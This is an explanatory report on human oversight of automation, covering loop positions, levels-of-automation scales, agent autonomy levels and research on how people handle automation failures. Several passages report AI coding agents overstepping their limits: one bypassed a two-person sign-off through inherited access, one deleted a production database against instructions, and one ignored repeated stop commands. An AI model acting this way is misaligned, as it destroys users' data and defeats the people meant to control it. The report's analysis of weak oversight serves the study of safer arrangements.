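# Why a human's position in the decision loop says little about oversight quality

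## What do "in the loop" and "levels of automation" mean?

Human oversight of automation means that a person is responsible for noticing and correcting an automated system's mistakes. Pilots have long overseen autopilots, and people now oversee weapons, hiring software and AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as running commands or using websites. Safety policies often describe oversight by the person's position. Someone who must approve an action is "in the loop", someone who watches and may step in is "on the loop", and someone who has no part in decisions while the system runs is "out of the loop". Engineers also use a finer, numbered scale of "levels of automation", which ranks systems by how much they decide and do without the person.

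### Supervising a machine

Suppose an operator on a ship wants a robot arm on the seabed to take a nut off a bolt. Steering every joint by hand is slow because the water is murky, the arm is clumsier than a hand and the signal may arrive late. So the operator gives the arm a short program. The arm grips the nut, rotates the gripper half a turn and tugs. If the tug meets more than a set resistance, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm lets go, returns to its starting position and turns the nut again. If the nut comes away freely, the program ends and the operator has control again. The operator watches throughout and can press a stop button or pull on the control stick to take over.

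In what engineers call supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed how supervisory control might work for undersea vehicles, from the control hardware to models of the operator's performance. By then, computers were small and cheap enough to help with such work, but nobody could build a robot that would do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself.

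A developer who supervises a coding agent has a similar job. The developer asks for a fix to a failing test, and the agent reads files, edits the code, runs the tests and reads the errors, repeating these steps until the tests pass. The developer can follow the log, interrupt the agent or undo an edit. An important difference is that the seabed operator wrote the program and so knows beforehand every kind of movement the arm can make, whereas the developer supplied only the goal and learns the steps as the agent takes them.

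### The three positions

The loop was originally a feedback loop. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off and measures again. Control engineers call such a loop "closed" because the result of each action feeds into the next one. Pedelty (1965), in *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*, written for NASA, divided control systems into closed-loop systems without a human in the loop and those with one. He described how engineers usually moved from the second kind to the first. They got a system working with a person in it, worked out what the person did, and designed machinery to do the same. They could remove the person if the machinery was precise and reliable enough; otherwise the person stayed and had less tedious work to do. The autopilot of the day kept an aircraft stable and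 on its heading, while the pilot still had to look out for storms and other aircraft. Pedelty's human was in the loop because no machine could yet do that part of the job, not as a safeguard.

Later writers added a position between the two and used the terms in arguments about safety. The definitions below apply throughout this report, and each uses the developer and the coding agent as its example.

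- A human in the loop is a person whose input or approval the system needs before its action takes effect. The agent shows each command to the developer and waits.
- A human on the loop is a person who watches a system that acts by default, and who can stop or change what it does. The agent runs its commands while the developer reads the log and can interrupt.
- A human out of the loop has no part in the running decision. The developer starts the agent in the evening and goes home.

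In human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, "out of the loop" also describes a supervisor who has lost track of what the system is doing. A developer who approves every command without following the work is in the loop by position but out of it in the human factors sense.

The meaning of "human-in-the-loop" varies by field. In machine learning, as *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out, the term covers an annotator who repeatedly labels examples that a learning system selects because its predictions on them are least certain. It also covers a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The annotator supplies training data and may never see the finished system make a decision, while the manager sees decisions but may never change one. If the recommendation takes effect unless the manager objects, the manager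 is on the loop by the definitions above.

Weapons policy uses all three positions. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, sorted robotic weapons into those that select targets and deliver force only on a human command, those that do so under an operator who can override them, and those that do so without any human input. The report helped popularise the labels, but it already treated position as insufficient, because it also counted weapons with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" if the human's supervision was limited enough.

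The US military has used other names for these arrangements. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) found that a Pentagon directive called the on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". The directive's broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covered both supervised and unsupervised weapons of this kind. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, writes in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Department of Defense's policy never mentions the loop, though officials still use the term. He cites a general who told senators in 2020 that the armed forces had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to decide fast enough. He also cites a 2024 White House framework that forbids agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

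AI governance treats these positions as methods of oversight. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* call for proper oversight mechanisms and name human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as possible ways to provide them. (A human "in command" decides whether and when to use the system.) Pedelty expected engineers to remove the person once the machinery was good enough, but the person's role is now to protect others from the machinery.

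All of these uses depend on which decision the loop contains, and that choice often goes unstated. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, the driver who steers and switches the cruise control on and off is in the loop. If the process is only keeping speed and distance, the same driver, doing the same things, is on the loop. The same problem arises daily with coding agents. A developer who approves a plan and then lets the agent carry it out unattended is in the loop for the plan and out of it for each command, so a company could truthfully use either label.

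### The ten levels and the four stages

Three positions only coarsely describe how a person and a computer divide a task. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale with ten levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated it in a compact form, which is roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
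| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

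At level 5, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". If the person does nothing, perhaps because they have fallen asleep, the computer doesn't act at level 5 but does at level 6. The person also moves from being in the loop at level 5 to being on the loop at level 6, which Baum and Laux regard as a change of kind, not of degree.

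The other steps on the scale mark different kinds of change. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the computer tells the person about an action it has already taken. A person at level 7 may count as on the loop if the action is reversible or still under way, but otherwise can do little except learn of it. The numbers therefore only rank the levels, so it makes no sense to call level 8 twice as automated as level 4.

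The scale also deals mostly with choosing and acting, although a machine can do a great deal before anyone reaches a choice. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore separated four stages of work, each of which a designer can automate to a low or a high level. On an undersea vehicle they might look like this:

1. Acquiring information: the vehicle sweeps its sonar and points its camera.
2. Analysing it: software marks a shape as a probable cable, or predicts where the current will carry the vehicle.
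3. Choosing an action: software recommends an approach path.
4. Carrying it out: the vehicle moves and the arm grips.

A single system can have a different level of automation at each stage. For instance, the vehicle might search and classify almost unaided while the operator picks the path and works the arm by hand.

Looking at each stage separately reveals differences that are lost in a single number. Suppose two developers approve every command, which puts them both at level 5. One has read the code and the error messages. The other has read only the agent's summary of them, so the agent has done nearly all of the acquiring and analysing. Their approvals look identical in a log, but the second developer is judging the agent's proposal on evidence that the agent selected.

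Sheridan and Verplank were working out the relative roles of human and computer in undersea tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give designers an objective way to decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Neither group set out to grade oversight. In Parasuraman and colleagues' method, the designer proposes a level of automation for each stage and then evaluates the proposal, chiefly by its consequences for human performance, and secondarily by how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. Reading the level as a safety rating therefore confuses the proposal with the result of the evaluation. A level might still predict how well people cope when automation fails, but that is an empirical question, which human factors researchers have since studied.

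### What good oversight would consist of

Judging an arrangement by its results requires other terms. The overseer is the person expected to notice and correct a system's harmful or mistaken actions. Oversight quality is how reliably an arrangement prevents or reverses harmful actions, weighed against the sound actions it blocks and the effort it takes. Two parts of oversight quality can be counted: the catch rate, which is the share of harmful or faulty actions the overseer stops, and false stops, which are sound actions the overseer blocks.

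An overseer's catch rate means little without the rate of false stops, and vice versa. Imagine an agent that proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. An overseer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but makes the agent useless. Another overseer stops 8 of the 10 harmful actions and 50 of the 990 sound ones, which is a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false-stop rate of about 5 per cent. Even at these rates, only 8 of the overseer's 58 interventions were warranted, and a person whose interventions are wrong about six times out of seven may well start to intervene less. Harmful actions are often much rarer than one in a hundred, and the rarer they are, the smaller the share of warranted interventions at the same two rates.

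Three further terms, all from human factors research, describe the state of the person. Situation awareness is knowing a system's current state, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. The seabed operator has it if they know that the gripper is closed, that the current is pushing the vehicle sideways and that the cable will soon snag. Complacency is checking automation too little because it has usually worked, as when a developer who has approved two hundred harmless commands stops reading new ones. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. Unlike complacency, it can affect someone who has looked at that evidence, such as a developer who sees the log of a failed test but still accepts the agent's statement that all tests passed.

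An overseer in any position that involves watching or approving can suffer from either. DiNapoli observes that being "in the loop" requires no minimum quality of involvement: an operator who understands the inputs and can shape the outcome is in the loop, and so is one who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on. Someone who reads a policy that gives only the overseer's position therefore learns little about whether anyone will stop a harmful action.

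## What does a person's position settle, and what does it leave open?

A person's position settles whether the system can act without them. Baum and Laux base their account of human involvement on that difference. They think the loop image obscures it, because "in" and "on" suggest how close the person is to the machine rather than what the person's contribution causes.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a gate, because no decision can be produced without that person's contribution. They compare a person on the loop to a switch, because the process runs without that person, who can only correct it.

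These definitions describe a process as a whole, not any single result. Suppose a developer watching a coding agent interrupts it just before it deletes a folder. The developer saved the folder, much as someone could have by refusing to approve the command. But the agent had already run fifty other commands without any action from the developer, so the developer is on the loop. An approver would have had to act on all fifty-one commands, even if they approved some without reading them.

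Being necessary is a demanding condition, because a person fails it if the system has any way to act without them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 publicly reported incidents, describes one such case. Amazon normally required two people to sign off changes to its live systems. In December 2025 its coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while working on a bug, which let it bypass the sign-off. The agent deleted and recreated an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. By Baum and Laux's definition, neither of the two people Amazon's rule required was in the loop, because the agent could act without them.

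On the ten-level scale, moving from level 5 to level 6 replaces the gate, where an action waits for a person's approval, with a switch, where it goes ahead unless the person stops it. A company might make that move to save its developers some clicking, but actions that used to wait while a developer was away would then go ahead. The numbering makes the change look like one more step because, as Baum and Laux explain, the scale ranks the degree of automation, not whether the person is causally necessary.

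### Correcting during, after and before

Baum and Laux divide the on-the-loop position by when the correction happens. A person can watch the system as it runs and intervene at once ("synchronous"). They can review its logs every day or week and adjust it afterwards ("asynchronous"). Or, before the system runs, they can set limits on what it may do ("anticipatory").

Only someone who intervenes while the system is running can change the decision it is making. A reviewer who finds on Friday that an agent deleted a customer's files on Tuesday may prevent the next deletion, but not that one. A person who sets limits in advance never deals with individual decisions, so they have to judge whether the limits are tight enough for all the decisions the system might make.

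Baum and Laux count limits on a system as correction only if the system is already deployed, the limits concern that particular deployment, and the person can revise them after inspecting how the system behaved. They set these conditions in reply to the objection that every designer would otherwise be on the loop, since every design choice limits what a system can do. A manager who bars an agent from the customer database, reads the logs and tightens the rule meets the conditions, but an engineer who made an irrevocable choice before the system's release does not.

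This meaning of "on the loop" is still broader than the usual one, in which somebody is watching. A company whose staff write rules and read monthly logs could claim to have humans on the loop even though nobody could stop any particular action. Baum and Laux suggest that setting limits in advance may still work when agents act too fast or on too large a scale for people to follow. That depends on the agents staying within the limits. In one incident Wang and colleagues describe, a company founder had told Replit's coding agent to make no changes, and the agent deleted the production database anyway.

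### One driver in several positions

Baum and Laux's example is a car that drives itself but needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and for the destination, which the car cannot set by itself. The car chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver can influence it only beforehand, by adjusting how sensitive the brakes are, if the car allows that.

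DiNapoli's driver changed position only when the description of the process changed, but this driver holds several positions on a single journey. That can cause trouble, because a person who helps run a process may find it harder to judge it independently. Baum and Laux define oversight as an on-the-loop role. In their view, someone who approves everything without thinking is in the loop but oversees nothing. An approver who does think has two roles, supplying a necessary step and checking the system.

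### When the person does nothing

A person's position mainly settles what happens when they don't respond, for instance because they have lost their signal or have forty other requests to deal with. The process stops if it requires their approval and continues if they only have a veto. This difference can matter a great deal.

Let *a* be the probability that the person deals with a given harmful action, and *c* the probability that they stop it if they do. With a veto, the action is prevented with probability *a* × *c*. With an approval requirement, that probability is (1 − *a*) + *a* × *c*, because the action also doesn't go ahead if the request is unanswered. The difference is 1 − *a*, the probability that the person doesn't deal with the action.

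If, for example, *a* were 0.6 and *c* were 0.5, the veto would prevent 30 per cent of harmful actions and the approval requirement would prevent 70 per cent. The approval requirement would also hold up 40 per cent of sound actions, if the person were equally likely to miss those. If the person dealt with everything, so that *a* was 1, both arrangements would prevent 50 per cent and the position would make no difference. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, so silence can hold up at most 3 per cent of the actions that need approval there.

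The wording on a screen doesn't always reveal the default. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, a documentation page for its coding agent Jules, tells users to click "approve plan" when they are ready for the agent to start writing code. It adds that if the user navigates away, Jules will eventually approve the plan on a timer. That timer makes the arrangement level 6, although the button suggests level 5.

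A harness is the program that runs an AI model's commands and decides which need permission. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes three ways a harness can handle a request that nobody answers. It can refuse the request after a time limit, wait indefinitely, or wait and send one reminder. Refusing keeps the work moving but answers on the person's behalf, while waiting can stall the work for good. Four of the five harnesses that Joshi tested on this point wait without a limit. None of these options lets the request through without an answer, unlike the timer in Jules.

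Joshi treats scheduled tasks separately because nobody may be there when they start. Some builders let these tasks run with the widest permissions, so a task that reads a malicious web page could act on it with full access to the computer and the network. Under Joshi's rule, an unwatched task should immediately refuse anything that needs a person's permission and record that nobody was there. Users must then redesign their automated tasks to work without asking. Joshi is a single developer who drew the catalogue largely from building one product, so it is a better guide to the available choices than to how common each one is.

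Stopping to wait for approval is safe only if doing nothing is safe. When an agent is about to delete files or send a payment, waiting usually causes little more than a delay. But a car that waited for approval before braking could hit whatever was in front of it. Whether silence should mean yes or no therefore depends on which mistake would be worse, and a policy that requires approval for everything treats silence as no in every case.

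### From evidence to a working stop

When the person does respond, several things have to go right before a harmful action is stopped. For harm that the overseer stops by recognising it, the probability is a product:

P(harm stopped) = P(evidence reaches the overseer) × P(noticed) × P(judged correctly) × P(decided in time) × P(the stop takes effect)

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. P(noticed), for example, is the probability that the overseer notices the evidence given that it reached them. Suppose an agent is about to run a clean-up command on the wrong folder. For the developer to prevent this, the folder's name has to appear somewhere they can see it. They then have to read it, realise that the folder contains something they need, and decide to stop the command before it runs, and the stop has to work.

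Wang and colleagues' incidents include failures at most of these steps. A user who asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing, and lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. Another company's agent wrote a reversed login check that admitted the people it should have blocked, and the fault reached more than 170 applications before anyone caught it. A third agent deleted a company's production database and backups in roughly nine seconds, leaving no time to decide anything. A woman who saw an agent deleting her emails in bulk repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but the commands had no effect. She had lost more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process.

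The table compares two overseers of the same agent, an approver who answers every request and a monitor who watches a log and can interrupt. All the numbers are invented.

| Step, given the steps before it | Approver | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence reaches the overseer | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Noticed | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Judged correctly | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Decided in time | 1 | 0.7 |
| The stop takes effect | 1 | 0.95 |
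| **Harm stopped** | **0.14** | **0.30** |

The approver's two 1s come from their position, because the agent waits for as long as the decision takes and a command without approval never runs. But this approver has seen so many harmless requests that they rarely read one properly, so they stop about half as much harm as the monitor. The figure of 0.14 is plausible for an approver, since paid testers in an experiment by Anthropic stopped 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands.

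If the agent gets faster and the monitor's chance of deciding in time falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the monitor stops 0.13 of the harm, slightly less than the approver, although neither person has changed position or become less attentive. The order would also reverse if the approver became attentive enough to notice half of the faults that reached them. They would then stop 0.36 of the harm, compared with the monitor's original 0.30.

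A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor, so this approver can't stop more than a fifth of the harm while the chance of noticing stays at 0.2. Perfect evidence would raise the product only from 0.14 to 0.16, whereas doubling the chance of noticing would raise it to 0.29. In practice, the factors also affect one another. For example, putting every detail into the request might improve the evidence but make the approver less likely to read it.

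A person's position in the loop may influence how carefully they look, but it doesn't determine it. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent asks them to approve but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, although they are in the loop both times. A developer may reject a plan without finding a fault in it, just because they prefer another approach, and plans may give people more to disagree with. Still, the gap suggests that people in the same position can apply very different amounts of scrutiny.

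People also move between positions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the coding agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to active monitoring, and argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. That is plausible, but the figures don't measure whether experienced users caught more harm. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

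### Autonomy levels for AI agents

For AI agents, the best-known successor to the ten-level scale is *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It also ranks by position, defining five levels by the role of the user. The last column below gives what its descriptions imply about a user who does nothing.

| Level | User's role | How the user takes part | If the user does nothing |
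|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work | The agent doesn't act |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | The agent continues with its own share |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Unspecified |
| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions | The agent holds back those actions and continues with the rest |
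| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and has an emergency off-switch | The agent continues |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent's developers designed it to operate without the user. They argue that developers can choose this independently of the agent's capability. To illustrate, they describe one agent handling the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI at each level of autonomy. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 4, the agent does nearly all the work and asks only for things such as a password or confirmation of the report's format. They also propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment.

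Such a certificate would be useful for showing other developers whether an agent stops to ask, but it would show much less about whether the user catches problems. At level 4, the approver is in the loop only for actions that trigger a request, and the level doesn't specify which ones do. Feng and colleagues list this among their open questions, along with how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". For level 5, they leave open what monitoring tools the user should have and how the off-switch should work. These questions cover many of the steps from getting evidence to stopping the agent.

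The essay doesn't rank the levels by safety. It points out that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that earns it alone. But it also suggests that a level 3 certificate could support an argument that an agent is safe in some high-stakes settings, because the agent will consult the user first. That argument only works if the user is likely to recognise a bad plan.

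The proposed test would not fill the gap either. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a user then gives it more and more help until it reaches a chosen success rate. The amount of help determines the level. This measures how much the agent needs the user to complete its tasks, not whether the user would stop a harmful action. Two agents could also receive the same level for very different reasons, one because its developers built it to ask for help and the other because it isn't good enough to finish alone.

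*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels to assess risk and holds that higher levels demand more rigorous controls. This is a reasonable rough guide, since nobody is there to catch an unattended agent's mistakes, but the level doesn't measure what the agent can do. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs unsupervised in the background and whose only tool is a calculator. That agent has high autonomy but can do little harm, while a level 4 agent with access to a hospital's records could do serious damage after one careless approval. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds a second scale for the agent's reach, and notes that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it.

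In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) object to ranking autonomy on any single scale because doing so hides the variables that matter most for risk. They would separately describe what an agent may change and with whose permission, how long its goals and credentials last, and how directly its actions affect the world. They also warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

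Incident reports suggest that a system's level of autonomy may be more closely related to how oversight fails than to whether it fails. Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into 12 types of failure and two bands of autonomy, and found every type in both bands. Of the 60 incidents in which people had no time to intervene, 54 involved high autonomy. Of the 152 in which a failure went undetected until it had affected later actions or people, 114 involved low autonomy. These counts don't show how often either failure happens in practice, because they include only reported incidents and the low band includes many chatbots that only produced text.

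## Do levels of automation predict how well people handle failures?

If people reliably handled failures worse at high levels of automation than at low ones, the level could serve as a safety rating. Many human factors researchers think they do, and call this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In their view, more automation improves results and reduces people's workload while it functions, but people do worse when it fails because they have lost track of what is happening.

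The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, which combined the results of 18 experiments. It is the best case for using a system's level of automation to predict how well people handle failures. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), three of whom worked on the meta-analysis, defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means "degree of automation").

### Ranking 18 experiments

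The experiments covered fields as different as aviation and process control, so the researchers ranked systems on a common scale, the degree of automation, which combines the level of automation with the stage of work automated. A system has a higher degree if it does more at the same stage, automates a later stage, or both. For example, sonar software that marks a probable cable has a lower degree than software that also recommends an approach path. The rule can't rank a system that does all of the analysis against one that does less analysis but some of the choosing, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

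The researchers then ranked the results within each experiment. A condition ranked above another if people did significantly better in it, and the two tied if the difference wasn't significant. Finally, the researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how far two orderings agree. Let *C* be the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one did better, and *D* the number in which it did worse. A standard formula that allows for ties is:

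τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*P* × *Q*)

Here *P* is the number of pairs that differ in automation and *Q* the number that differ in performance. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people perform best with the highest and equally well with the other two. Then *C* is 2, *D* is 0, *P* is 3 and *Q* is 2, so tau is 2/√6, or about 0.82. A tau of +1 means performance rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell each time. An experiment with no significant differences counted as 0.

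The averages across experiments were as follows.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.509 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.242 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the level of automation is less strongly linked to performance after a failure than to routine performance. If there were no ties, an average of −0.337 would mean that people did worse in the more automated of two conditions about two times in three. People did worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four.

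Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. An experiment where automation delayed people's reactions by two seconds and one where it made them crash could both produce a tau of −1. The average therefore shows how consistently performance fell, but not how many more failures ended badly.

"Failure" had a narrow meaning here too. The second row of the table covers only complete breakdowns of the automation, when people had to resume the task by hand. Someone overseeing an AI agent more often has to notice that a running agent has made a mistake. The meta-analysis did include experiments in which people followed bad advice or missed something that the automation had failed to report, but it counted those mistakes as signs of poor situation awareness and combined them with direct tests of what people knew. It therefore has no separate figure for how often people caught the automation's mistakes.

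### A possible threshold

The trade-off was much stronger in the six experiments that compared automating the analysis of information with automating the choice of action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers argued that people who choose actions themselves keep track of the situation, and so are better prepared to take over. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from a team that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. A threshold between automating analysis and automating choice is plausible, but other groups need to test it.

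If the threshold is real, it falls between choosing an action and having a system choose it, not between being in the loop and being on the loop. A developer who reads a coding agent's diagnosis and decides what to do about it is on the safer side. A developer who approves the agent's commands is on the other side, along with one who only watches the log, because in both cases the agent has already chosen the action. A rule that requires approval would keep developers in the loop but not give them the part of the work that, on this account, keeps people aware, which is choosing the action.

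Some evidence favours leaving part of a task to the person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment on weapon release. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target while the pilot kept control of the weapon. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, but their speed doesn't show how often they would have held fire at a wrong target.

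Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), one of the 18 experiments, found the harm at a different stage. Thirty people did a simulated control task in which the person, the computer or both could monitor the displays, generate options, select one and carry it out. Automating the carrying out of actions helped most in normal conditions, but people who no longer did this themselves recovered worse when the automation failed. Automating the selection of options was associated with higher situation awareness and lower workload, although the threshold would suggest lower awareness.

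In that experiment, performance was also significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This is a problem for any single scale, because sharing a function would normally rank between leaving it to the person and giving it to the machine. Performance therefore fell and then rose again along the scale, which a trend line through all the levels would miss.

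### Students and professionals

Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) objected that such results may not carry over to complex workplaces, where skilled people do work they know well. They picked out the four experiments whose participants were not students. A dash means the experiment supplied no data for that measure.

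| Participants and task | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing drones, which was outside their expertise | −0.816 | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel in futuristic scenarios | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers in a medium-fidelity simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots in a full simulator | +1 | – | – |

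Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a failure, and it found no significant effect. The pilots' results fit the prediction that automation helps in routine work, but the drone operators' results contradict it. As Jamieson and Skraaning argue, these results provide very little support for predictions about complex work.

A tie is weak evidence against the lumberjack effect, because it means only that the experiment didn't detect a difference, and experiments with so few people could easily have missed a real one. The drone experiment had six participants, and the one with futuristic scenarios had three in each condition. The air traffic controllers did somewhat better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.14).

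Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported a more realistic test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out procedures in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. A computerised system gave them four degrees of support, the lowest being manual. While a crew was testing the plant's pressure relief system, one valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to shut off the flow with another valve. A later disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system back into use, so the stuck valve caused trouble again.

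More automation had no detectable effect on the crews' workload or on how well they handled the failure. Their measured situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, whereas in this experiment the plant failed and the aid kept working. A proper test would have made the aid unavailable, or had it recommend a wrong step. They thought it quite plausible that a working aid would help a crew deal with a broken valve. The distinction matters for testing the theory, but an overseer has to handle both kinds of failure, so a level of automation is less useful as a safety rating if it predicts performance in only one of them.

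They also objected that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether gains in normal conditions came with losses during failures. The experiment therefore can't test the whole trade-off, but the objection doesn't affect the narrower finding that crews with more automation handled the stuck valve about as well as the others.

The objection to the awareness measure is more serious. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant parameters had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts'. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. The measure may have captured general knowledge of the plant, so the rise in "awareness" is poor evidence that the operators better understood what was happening.

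Finally, only eight crews took part, which may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since they reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect of automation on response time or performance. They estimated that this analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (its statistical power). That largely answers the complaint about eight crews, unless the true effect is smaller. They suggested that the operators' ratings may have reflected dislike of the new automation or unfamiliarity with it. That is possible, but experienced operators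 may also notice a risk that a few test scenarios don't reveal.

The same pair reanalysed other simulator studies in a set of slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In one study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but didn't affect workload, awareness or performance during failures. In another, automation brought a plant from a cold start to half power, and experts searched the recordings for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, but closer study didn't reveal the expected loss of performance. These results make a strong, universal lumberjack effect less likely. But they all come from one research programme in one industry, so they can't show that skilled people in general are immune to it.

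### What counts as a failure?

The dispute about the stuck valve grew into a wider one about how to define automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), by Skraaning and Jamieson, argued that earlier definitions were either too narrow or too broad to test predictions about human performance. A journal published the paper with 15 commentaries.

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft show why the definition of an automation failure matters. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that a flight control system pushed the nose down because a wrong sensor reading indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. The software followed its rules, so on a narrow definition only the sensor failed. That distinction didn't help the pilots, who also faced a string of alarms. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that operators regard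 any loss of the automation's support, or any erroneous behaviour, as a failure of the automation.

Even some defenders of the lumberjack effect accepted that the stuck valve was a realistic failure, but they objected that each crew met one in all four scenarios and so could hardly have been surprised after the first. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the valve and the disturbance changed each time, and that some crews never found the solution. Still, a crew that has just dealt with one stuck valve is probably better prepared for the next. People generally detect a first failure less well than later ones, so an experiment with repeated failures may make oversight look better than it would be in a plant where valves rarely stick.

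People may also respond differently depending on what they think has failed. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke describes an experiment in which teams of three took reconnaissance photographs with a remotely piloted aircraft. One member of each team was working with the researchers and played an AI teammate. When a display failed, the other two shared the missing information and carried on. When the "AI" misunderstood them, they kept repeating their request and often moved on without the photograph. Some assumed they were at fault because the AI must know the task better than they did. Such expectations could determine whether an overseer challenges an agent's mistake, but levels of automation don't include them.

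### Repairing the scales or dropping them

By 2018, researchers were debating whether the scales were worth keeping. A special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* opened with a paper by David Kaber, who had worked on levels of automation for two decades. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* described the special issue as an attempt to help research catch up with the rapid development of automated cars, trucks and drones.

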